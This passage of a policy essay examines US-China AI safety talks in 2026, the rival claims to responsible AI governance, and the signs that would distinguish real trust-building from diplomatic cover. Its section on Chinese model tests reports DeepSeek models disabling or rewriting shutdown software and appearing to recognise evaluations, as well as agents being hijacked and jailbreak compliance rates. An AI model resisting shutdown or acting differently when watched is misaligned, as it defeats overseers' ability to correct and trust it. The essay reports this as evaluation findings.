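There is little evidence so far that AI safety talks have taken the place of stricter rules. No American or Chinese official, and no leading AI company, appears to have publicly cited the US-China talks as a reason to reject such rules.

Opponents of regulation usually point to the race itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) identifies their central argument as the claim that racing ahead without safety measures improves national security. Bessent, for example, said in September that the United States couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause." This argument depends on the rival being reckless, so successful safety talks would make it harder to use.

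The nearest thing to displacement was Trump's post before the September summit, in which he cited China's supposed agreement to argue against new limits. But he was relying on China's position rather than the talks, and he had rejected international control of AI earlier that week.

The prospect of talks did not quieten Congress. Plans for them had been public since July, yet Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, described legislators on 11 September as "putting out bills rapidly". What they did after the summit would be a better test, because they could then have told voters that the president was dealing with the problem.

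A domestic agreement is a more likely candidate. On 29 September, days after the summit, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the companies promised internal safety controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. A legislator who wanted to avoid a vote on AI safety could easily point to it, although its text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Gan adds that even a law based on the accord would leave each company free to choose its own speed.

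A lack of public statements is weak evidence that displacement isn't happening. Politicians who lose interest in a bill seldom explain why, and a campaign can lose public attention without anyone arguing against it. The partial test ban reduced pressure for a complete one mainly by removing the fallout that had worried people. But talks can also strengthen demands by giving campaigners an occasion to make them. The Center for American Progress, for instance, wrote its agenda for slowing AI development specifically for the September meeting.

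American officials have used arms talks as an argument against restraint before. In March 1985, as arms talks with the Soviet Union opened in Geneva, President Reagan asked Congress to pay for 21 more MX missiles, each able to carry ten warheads. He argued that a refusal would undercut his negotiators. The chief negotiator flew home to help persuade Congress, and the House of Representatives narrowly approved the money.

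An American official could similarly argue that Congress shouldn't limit American AI companies while the government is trying to get something from China in return. That argument would make little sense today, because the SI Dialogue isn't negotiating any limits, but it would become more persuasive if the two governments began to negotiate them.

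## When is a claim to be a responsible AI power only a claim?

A government can benefit from AI safety talks without agreeing to anything in them. Taking part makes it look responsible, and that reputation can bring it partners, customers and influence over international rules, and can reduce pressure at home.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China set up in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among the founders, and reports that Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. No major Western democracy joined. As host and main sponsor, China will have more say than most members over its work.

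A reputation for safety also helps to sell AI. China's internet regulator published a new safety framework in 2025. An official commentary, quoted by Alex Colville in an article for the China Media Project, said the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. American officials tell customers that foreign AI is unsafe and that they should buy American.

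The US government probably benefits more than the Chinese government when domestic demands for new rules weaken, because Chinese citizens have fewer ways to make such demands.

A government can want these rewards and still be sincere, since a careful state would enjoy them too. It is more useful to ask about its conduct. Does a binding rule back the promise, and can the public read that rule? Does anyone independent of the government check the results and publish them? Has the government ever held back a model for safety reasons?

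### China's promises and China's rules

Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum for China's overseas investment programme. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's founding agreement commits it to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. At WAICO's launch, Xi said that AI must stay "always under human control", the phrase he repeated at both autumn summits. That phrase is vague enough that his government can keep using it without changing anything.

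But China does have binding rules. Companies must label AI-generated content and report incidents. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised several practices that Chinese law requires, although no Chinese company made their top three. The strictest rules concern what models say, and *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a LessWrong post, calls them far more onerous than American or European rules on catastrophic risk. Chinese companies must filter their training data and test models extensively before release, mainly to prevent subversive output. Regulators who can enforce these rules could presumably also require thorough tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

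China may be starting to act on its claim to be a responsible AI power. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, China's 2025 framework covers AI that helps with biological weapons or copies itself beyond human control. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models that year and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. But the essay also says that talk about AI risk is still more common in China than policy.

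Chinese institutions publish less about individual models. A government research institute, CAICT, assessed 15 models from three Chinese companies in July 2025 and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the institute's results leave out the models' names. China's AI safety association mainly represented the country in international discussions when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied it, and did not seem set up to test models itself, though foreigners often compare it with the British and American testing institutes.

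China's promise of control is hardest to reconcile with its support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The developer can't recall such a model or stop users from removing its safeguards, and China itself warns in its 2025 framework that open models make misuse easier. Colville writes that open source has been a key national strategy since the 2021 five-year plan, and thinks this makes a reversal impossible. In a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026), the Republican chairs call the release of open models a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent.

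But openness has safety benefits too. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's models, but that the closed models' safeguards had blocked the attempt. Roytburg reports that the team used an open Chinese model instead.

### Who tested DeepSeek's safeguards?

The best-known evidence against China's claims comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives two striking results for the most secure of the three, R1-0528:

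- AI agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task.
- It complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The American models complied with 8%.

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, had an interest in these results. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI had tested an earlier DeepSeek model within a week of its release, but that the results were then held up for months while Commerce's leaders hesitated.

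None of this makes the numbers wrong. Colville got dangerous instructions from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models in about five minutes, using a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. But he is a critic of Beijing, so findings from Chinese testers corroborate the numbers better than his do.

The 2025 figures describe old models, although the *Foreign Affairs* essay still relied on them in April 2026. The results that CAISI (2026) published for DeepSeek V4 Pro that May covered capability and cost, not safeguards. More recent evidence on safeguards comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which it produced with Britain's AI Security Institute. Two Beijing groups have also tested newer DeepSeek models. Fangcun AI did so without DeepSeek's money, as described in AsiaOne's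 *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but could not change or block the findings.

| Published | Tester | Model | Main finding on safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | No publicly available hijacking attack worked, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models |
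| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks |
| October 2026 | Fangcun AI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning of shutdown, but in 2% when told to allow it |
| November 2026 | Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | Rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant tests without added guardrails, and in 12% with them |

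These tests measured different things, so they don't show a trend. But the GLM-5.2 result suggests that at least one Chinese company had made its models much harder to hijack. Concordia also found V4 Pro much safer than the version released in April, though deliberate attacks still lowered its safety scores by 40 to 65 points out of 100. Both Beijing groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, and so could behave differently in normal use.

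The comparisons with American models also need some care. For GLM-5.2, CAISI tested American models' safeguards with the developers' outer filters switched on and Chinese models' safeguards without any, because a person who downloads a Chinese model gets none. This is a fair way to measure the danger from misuse, but a less fair way to measure how careful Chinese companies are with the services they run themselves.

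The tests also don't compare the two governments directly. American companies built stronger safeguards largely without a federal law requiring them. The results count against Beijing's claims mainly because its regulators enforce strict rules on political content but have not held companies to a similar standard on help with dangerous tasks. Chinese developers have started to seek outside checks anyway. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release.

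### What Washington says and what it does

The United States made its own bid to be seen as responsible in February 2023, when the Biden administration issued a political declaration on military AI. More than 50 countries eventually joined, though not China. Those that joined promised, among other things, to test military AI systems and to be able to switch off any that behaved in unintended ways. The declaration has no legal force. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that sentence from the final text, released in November. A year later, Biden and Xi agreed to much the same commitment on nuclear weapons.

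The Trump administration presents light regulation as the responsible choice. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. In September he and Lutnick hosted ministers from the G20 group of large economies, who agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ministers want "secure, reliable, trustworthy" technology and expect to get it from policies that promote innovation. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that they agreed to regulate sector by sector, avoid creating new AI regulators and consider the cost of delaying new products. G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles in December.

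Kratsios told reporters that China had signed too, according to Rozen and Whittington. Less than seven weeks earlier, Xi had launched WAICO as a milestone in AI governance. China could support both because neither obviously requires it to change how it develops AI.

The American government has acted more strictly on AI than its public statements suggest. In September 2026 Trump called fears about AI a hoax and wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*. But in June he had signed an order for a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. The order gave officials no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), but they used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks. OpenAI also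 agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress says the result amounts to a secret licensing system.

The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but has never published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. One nonprofit, Protect Democracy, went to court, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary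 AI Framework for Covered Models".

| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a binding rule? | Yes, on content, labelling and incident reports | No general federal law; export controls in particular cases |
| Can the public read it? | Yes | Not the review framework |
| Does anyone publish independent checks? | Two Beijing groups have named DeepSeek; state tests mostly leave out names | CAISI names models, but belongs to the government |
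| Has the government held back a model over its dangers? | No publicly known case | Yes, for weeks |

China has published rules, but they mostly don't address the worst dangers. The United States has acted on some of those dangers without publishing its rules. It delayed products from its own leading companies, which makes the delays the most costly precaution either government is known to have taken. They would improve its reputation more if other governments could see what standard the companies had to meet. Outsiders can't tell whether officials were applying a consistent safety policy or deciding case by case.

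### What Britain kept from its summit

A bid for prestige can leave something useful behind, as Britain's did. In November 2023, the country hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. Britain also opened an AI Safety Institute to test models.

Britain's enthusiasm then faded. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, like the United States, refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but its government put off the bill.

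The summit helped to create an institute with staff, a budget and technical skills, though Prime Minister Rishi Sunak may have wanted the summit partly for the attention. The institute outlasted his government, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, a week after the model's release.

### When an insincere promise binds

Even a promise with no institution behind it can become useful to other people. Soviet leaders signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 mainly because it included Western acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. In exchange, the Soviet leaders agreed to respect human rights and to make it easier for families to reunite and for people and information to cross borders. They did not expect these terms to change how they governed.

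*Pravda* printed the whole text of the Helsinki Final Act, which it had not done with the ban on biological weapons. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected evidence of broken promises and sent it to the governments that had signed. Activists formed similar groups in other Soviet republics, and in January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Final Act in their own appeal, Charter 77. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, and Western diplomats raised the cases of individual prisoners at review conferences.

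For the first decade the Soviet government mostly responded with arrests. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile, and by September 1982 so few of the group's members remained free that they dissolved it. This changed only under Gorbachev, who wanted the West's trust. His government released Orlov in 1986 and accepted much stronger human-rights terms in Vienna in January 1989. That December Václav Havel, one of the first spokesmen of Charter 77, became president of Czechoslovakia.

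The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the Helsinki Final Act contributed substantially to the fall of communism. Economic failure and Gorbachev's own choices probably mattered more, and the dissidents would have had grievances without any agreement. But the Final Act let them accuse their government of breaking its own word, which was harder to dismiss as foreign propaganda. It also led to regular meetings where their supporters abroad could repeat the accusation.

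China has responded to this kind of pressure over gene editing. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had secretly edited the genes of newborn twins. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, the government first hailed the work as a breakthrough, then punished him after scientists around the world objected. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. The essay adds that Chinese rules now match Western ones "at least on paper".

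### Who could hold either government to its AI promises?

Americans have more ways to try. Protect Democracy can keep suing for the framework. Members of Congress have demanded hearings on the Hugging Face attack, and state attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI over it. An Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. But these efforts mostly enforce American laws, not promises to China. The September texts are not treaties, and an American court probably wouldn't order a president to use the incident channel.

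Trump has also promised little, so his critics have few of his words to quote. One of his strongest statements appears in China's account of the September summit, which reports him saying that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Stan reports that the White House had not published its own account by the following morning.

In China, anyone who founded a group to monitor the government's promises would risk imprisonment, as Orlov did. Xi's phrase about human control may still protect researchers who report that a model resists shutdown, because they can present their work as support for his policy. Fangcun's report, which included shutdown in its tests, was an unusual public criticism of a leading Chinese company's model. Researchers could use the phrase this way when criticizing companies, but accusing the state or the army of losing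 control of an AI system would be much more dangerous.

Foreign governments could apply some pressure too. Brazil or Indonesia could ask at a WAICO meeting what tests a Chinese model had passed before its release. The rivals already quote each other's standards. In its September post, China's state broadcaster asked why Washington shouldn't first require third-party audits of its own companies. Congress also had Cold War motives when it took up the Soviet dissidents' complaints, but that didn't make the complaints false. But a rival will tend to raise only the failures that suit it.

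Evidence would be harder to get than it was in the 1970s. A Soviet citizen who was refused permission to emigrate knew it and could tell Orlov's group. If an AI system escaped its developers' control inside a laboratory, perhaps only a few employees would know. A vague promise of human control would help them only if they could publish what they had seen without losing their jobs or freedom.

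## Which observable signs separate trust-building from cover?

Outsiders can rarely see inside a laboratory or a cabinet meeting, so they have to judge the US-China talks by conduct that both governments know others are watching. International relations scholars disagree about how much outsiders can learn from such conduct.

### Can great powers read each other's intentions?

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. By intentions he means its plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. Only a handful of people know these plans, and they can lie about them. Sebastian Rosato's summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, goes through the clues that other scholars trust:

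- *Arms cuts.* Great powers seldom make large ones, because cuts could leave them vulnerable.
- *Defensive weapons.* Governments could not tell these from offensive weapons at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, and a great power needs both kinds anyway.
- *Institutions.* Bodies such as the League of Nations did not allow penalties against members that broke the rules, so joining proved little.
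- *Past conduct.* This is informative only while the same leader has the same goals in much the same circumstances.

A state planning aggression also has strong reasons to look peaceful. Even a correct judgement of a state's intentions can go out of date when leaders or technology change.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to him in *Correspondence*. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd had both built theories in which a government never becomes certain about its rival and doesn't need to. It acts on how likely it thinks the rival is to be hostile, so even partial information can change what it does. Two other respondents, Mark Haas and John Owen, had studied how ideology affects which states trust each other, and their work gives little reason to expect trust between Washington and Beijing.

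Rosato is most convincing about the future. Western governments that trusted Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990 were largely right about him, but they could learn very little from this about the Russian government that invaded Ukraine in 2022. He is less convincing if he means that governments can't learn enough to cooperate at all, because the confidence they need depends on what they stand to lose. The AI talks also raise a narrower question than his, because an observer only has to know whether China and the United States are using the talks to prepare for limits or to protect a race, not whether either would ever start a war.

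### When a sign counts

A sign is useful only if it is much likelier under one account than under the other. A second meeting or an answered hotline call is weak evidence because officials would probably do both either way. Admitting inspectors is rarer. Suppose an observer thinks trust-building and cover are equally likely, and that a government would admit inspectors 40% of the time when building trust and 5% of the time when seeking cover. If the government admits them, the probability of trust-building rises to 89%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 39%. A step this demanding is therefore much stronger evidence when it happens than when it doesn't.

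Several weak signs might together provide strong evidence of trust-building. *Against Optimism*, a chapter in Rosato's later book on the subject, rejects this argument, among others, but the arithmetic supports it if the signs are independent. Five independent signs, each twice as likely under trust-building as under cover, would raise the probability of trust-building from 50% to 97%. If all five came from a single decision to look cooperative before a summit, they would count as one sign, and the probability would be 67%. Signs that come from different agencies in different months are therefore stronger evidence than a cluster around a leaders' meeting.

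Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, sorts costly signals in AI by when the sender pays:

- *Tying hands* means making a public promise, for example to test models, which costs something only if the government breaks it.
- *Sunk costs* are paid at the start, as with building test facilities.
- *Instalment costs* come later, as with continuing to account for the chips in data centres.
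- *Reducible costs* are also paid at the start, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in models that people can interpret is one example.

A cooperative measure is better evidence of trust-building if it would burden an insincere government more than a sincere one. This matters more than how much the measure costs. A test facility costs the same whether a government is sincere or not, and a government that only wanted to race would find it useful. Accounting for chips is more revealing because it would trouble a government that was hiding a training run much more than one that wasn't.

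Advanced AI makes all signs of restraint harder to trust. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe a *power shift* problem, in which a sacrifice that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger, so an aggressive state could make the sacrifice and wait. They also describe a *type shift* problem, in which a government's aims may be sincere now but change once it could dominate everyone. Signs are therefore more credible if they require continued sacrifice or make it harder for a government to act on a later change of mind.

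### Signs inside the talks

*Disclosure of one's own incidents* would be among the best signs of trust-building. A government would warn its rival about a failure of its own country's model before a victim or a journalist found it. The evidence would be in the channel's records, which will probably stay private, and in the timelines that affected companies publish. A government could still mislead by reporting only what the rival was about to discover. Who discloses also matters. OpenAI's statement about the Australian health statistics service counts in the company's favour, but it isn't a warning from Washington to Beijing.

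Delegation lists would show whether technical staff attend the talks. The mismatch between delegations that Brookings saw at Geneva in 2024 may have been smaller than it sounds, because Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the supporting agencies. Trade negotiators took over the talks in 2026, and the governments have not published a list of members.

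Experts can also attend to find the other side's weaknesses. Jeannette Chu, a former American official in Chow's report, spoke of learning how to exploit China's vulnerabilities as well as understand them. A delegation sent for that purpose would include much the same engineers as one sent to fix the weaknesses.

*Scheduled meetings that both governments still attend after a quarrel* would be stronger evidence of trust-building than any single meeting. Older channels have a poor record. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after a mid-air collision in 2001. The two defence ministries' telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call, and China left it unused during the Taiwan dispute of 2022 and the balloon dispute of 2023.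 Meeting dates are easy to check if governments publish them. But officials can attend and say nothing of substance, so a meeting is stronger evidence if it produces a document that somebody has to act on.

*A widening agenda* is evidence of trust-building only if the new subjects could lead to limits on development. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests that protecting children and helping workers through job losses may be the least sensitive subjects and so the easiest way to show goodwill. These are worthwhile, but the governments could discuss them for years without getting closer to a limit. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November, proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system, which could lead to requirements that delay a product.

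A narrow agenda isn't proof of bad faith either. In the Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want to keep the dialogue a technical exchange that doesn't seek a treaty or shared norms, because they think bargaining would spoil it. They would postpone red lines and release restrictions until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

### Signs at home

A government that believes what its diplomats say about a danger should have *domestic rules that match the promise*. The evidence is in published laws, penalties and delayed releases, but it can mislead because governments also regulate AI for other reasons, such as controlling political speech or keeping technology from a rival. A good check is whether the rules have ever led to a penalty or delay for one of the country's own leading companies because of the danger the diplomats named.

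*Money and computing power spent on safety* should appear in budgets, staffing and the share of computing time that laboratories give it. Budget labels can be ambiguous, since a line for "AI security" might fund either model testing or cyber weapons. Research on verifying limits is a better sign, because a country that never meant to accept a limit would have little use for it, except perhaps to learn how to evade one. Staffing matters because, according to the Asia Society, leaders' approval yields "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up.

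### Signs that would hurt a cheat

*Acceptance of outside checks* would mean letting someone the government doesn't control examine an unreleased model, a data centre or a test record, and publish the findings. Governments can weaken this sign by choosing a friendly examiner or by offering only models that anyone can already download. Refusal is ambiguous too, since a company could be hiding something or could be worried about giving a rival state a tool for cyberattacks. Brookings reports that Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, Anthropic's model with unusual hacking ability, and that no Chinese institution joined the company's programme for using it to strengthen software.

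The last sign is *terms that bind the proposer as well as the rival*. A quick test is whether the proposer would still sign if the two countries' names were swapped. Drafts and negotiating positions would provide evidence, but governments seldom publish them. Identical terms can still burden one side more, and a state may offer to give up something it had already decided to abandon.

### The record to December 2026

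The table applies the same questions to both governments. "Unknown" means that the public record up to 5 December 2026 doesn't settle the matter.

| Sign | How much it would reveal | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosing its own incidents | A lot | Unknown | Unknown |
| Technical staff in the room | A little | Yes in 2024; unknown for 2026 | Partly in 2024; unknown for 2026 |
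| Calendar kept after a quarrel | A fair amount | Unknown | Unknown |
| Matching domestic rules | A fair amount | Partly: it has delayed models, under an unpublished framework | Partly: it enforces published rules, mostly on other dangers |
| Money and computing power | A fair amount | Not scored | Not scored |
| Outside checks | A lot | None in the published texts | None in the published texts |
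| Widening agenda | A lot, if it reaches limits | Partly: testing and military use, but not pace | Unknown: no detailed public agenda |
| Terms that bind the proposer | A lot | None yet | None yet |

The calendar row depends on the exchange promised for November. In September Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen about two months later to discuss AI risks and the warning channel, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold further AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months"). On November 24th, five days after the leaders had met in Shenzhen, a caption in Caixin still described the next round as set for that month. If officials held the talks as planned, they did so within days of new American chip controls, and both governments would deserve some credit.

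The American agenda has grown, at least as Bessent describes it. In May he spoke of keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". By September he had added runaway agents, and in November he added testing before release and human judgement. After Shenzhen he announced the understanding on military decisions. Xiao wrote in early September that Beijing had not set out a clear public agenda and had left the United States to shape much of the discussion. China could have a detailed agenda in private, so its lower score here partly measures openness.

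Money and computing power remain unscored because a fair comparison would have to count government, military and company spending the same way in both countries. The incident channel would apply to both countries equally, but it gets no credit under the final sign because it doesn't yet oblige either to do anything.

Neither government clearly shows any of the signs that would reveal a lot, so the table should not change anyone's view much. The "partly" entries on domestic rules are the most informative because enforcement has burdened companies to some extent, but each government had other reasons for what it did.

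### Signs too cheap to count

Joint statements, summit photographs and new forums, like hotlines, are easy for any government to supply. MacCarthy and Schonander explain why the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was also easy to make. Each government already wanted humans to control the decision to use these weapons, so the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The statement may still reassure people, but neither leader changed a policy to make it.

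A public promise can constrain a government if somebody will punish it for breaking that promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections. A promise about AI would constrain a government more if a domestic court or regulator could enforce it.

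Political leaders may be the people most easily impressed by signs that require little sacrifice from the sender. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that observers' biases and their organisations' habits affect which signs they believe. Leaders tend to rely on vivid personal impressions, sometimes at the expense of evidence that required more sacrifice, while intelligence agencies concentrate on military inventories. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, so each had many chances to form such impressions. Their intelligence agencies were presumably counting chips and data centres. Neither personal impressions nor hardware counts would reveal a change in how seriously officials tested models.

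Some hostile signs are equally weak evidence. Chip controls, boasts about winning and larger training runs don't show that the talks are cover, because supporters of the stepping-stone view also expect the racing to continue at first. Secrecy doesn't show it either, since sincere officials might keep an incident report private to protect the company that made it.

### When officials mean it and their leaders use it

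The gap between Washington's public statements and its private diplomacy in September 2026 may reflect different aims within the government. Officials on both sides may have wanted warnings while their presidents wanted credit. Xi also seems to have had an audience in mind, since Roytburg observed that Xi's language about human control closely resembled what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before.

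Even one official can send mixed messages. About two weeks after saying that the United States couldn't pause, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face and said the labs could slow down whenever they liked. The two statements are compatible if he meant that one company may slow down while the country keeps going, but a Chinese listener could reasonably wonder which statement was policy.

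If officials are sincere and leaders are not, the signs should differ by rank. Officials can send engineers, keep appointments and write definitions without much help from above, but they can't pass a law, admit inspectors or accept a binding limit. Several years of good technical meetings with no progress on anything that needs a president's signature would fit this mixed case better than pure trust-building or pure cover. Xiao describes a similar gap between the companies and universities that understand advanced AI and the governments that have authority over it.

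Two leaders might also want a limit while their security services treat the talks as a chance to collect intelligence. Delegations would then keep asking about the other side's capabilities while revealing little about their own, even after friendly summits.

The mixed case also shows why sincerity can't settle whether talks are a stepping stone or cover, since both views are claims about what talks lead to. Most of these signs concern motives, so a full test also has to look at results. Honest officials could reassure the public so well that pressure for a limit disappears, while cynical leaders could leave behind a trained staff and an agreed definition that their successors use.

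### What would count against each view by the end of 2027?

People on both sides could explain away almost anything after the fact, so it helps to name the tests now. Four developments by 31 December 2027 would count against the stepping-stone view:

- The governments hold fewer than three official AI exchanges during 2027, or still have no shared definition of an incident.
- One of them conceals a serious failure that harms the other country.
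- Neither pays for work on verifying a limit, and the talks never reach the question of what should happen to a model that fails a test.
- Officials cite the dialogue as a reason to reject or delay stricter rules at home.

The last would be direct evidence for the cover view. The following would count against it:

- A government warns its rival about a failure that the rival could not have found alone.
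- Both accept an outside check on something they could have kept hidden.
- They agree on a rule that delays at least one important model in each country.
- Either government tightens its own rules and credits the dialogue with helping to write them.

A rule that delayed models in both countries would be strong evidence against the cover view. The lack of such a rule after 15 months would be only weak evidence against the stepping-stone view, since experts on nuclear testing met for two decades before governments used their work. Supporters can't rely on that precedent indefinitely, because AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did.

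Even an agreed limit would not be proof that the dialogue had helped. If a terrible accident frightened both governments into agreeing to a limit, they might have done so without any earlier talks, as Kennedy and Khrushchev probably would have without the hotline. The dialogue would deserve credit if the negotiators used its definitions, test methods or people.

The talks could also lapse, as they did after Geneva. If nobody had learned anything useful from them or used them to avoid stricter rules, that would count against both views.
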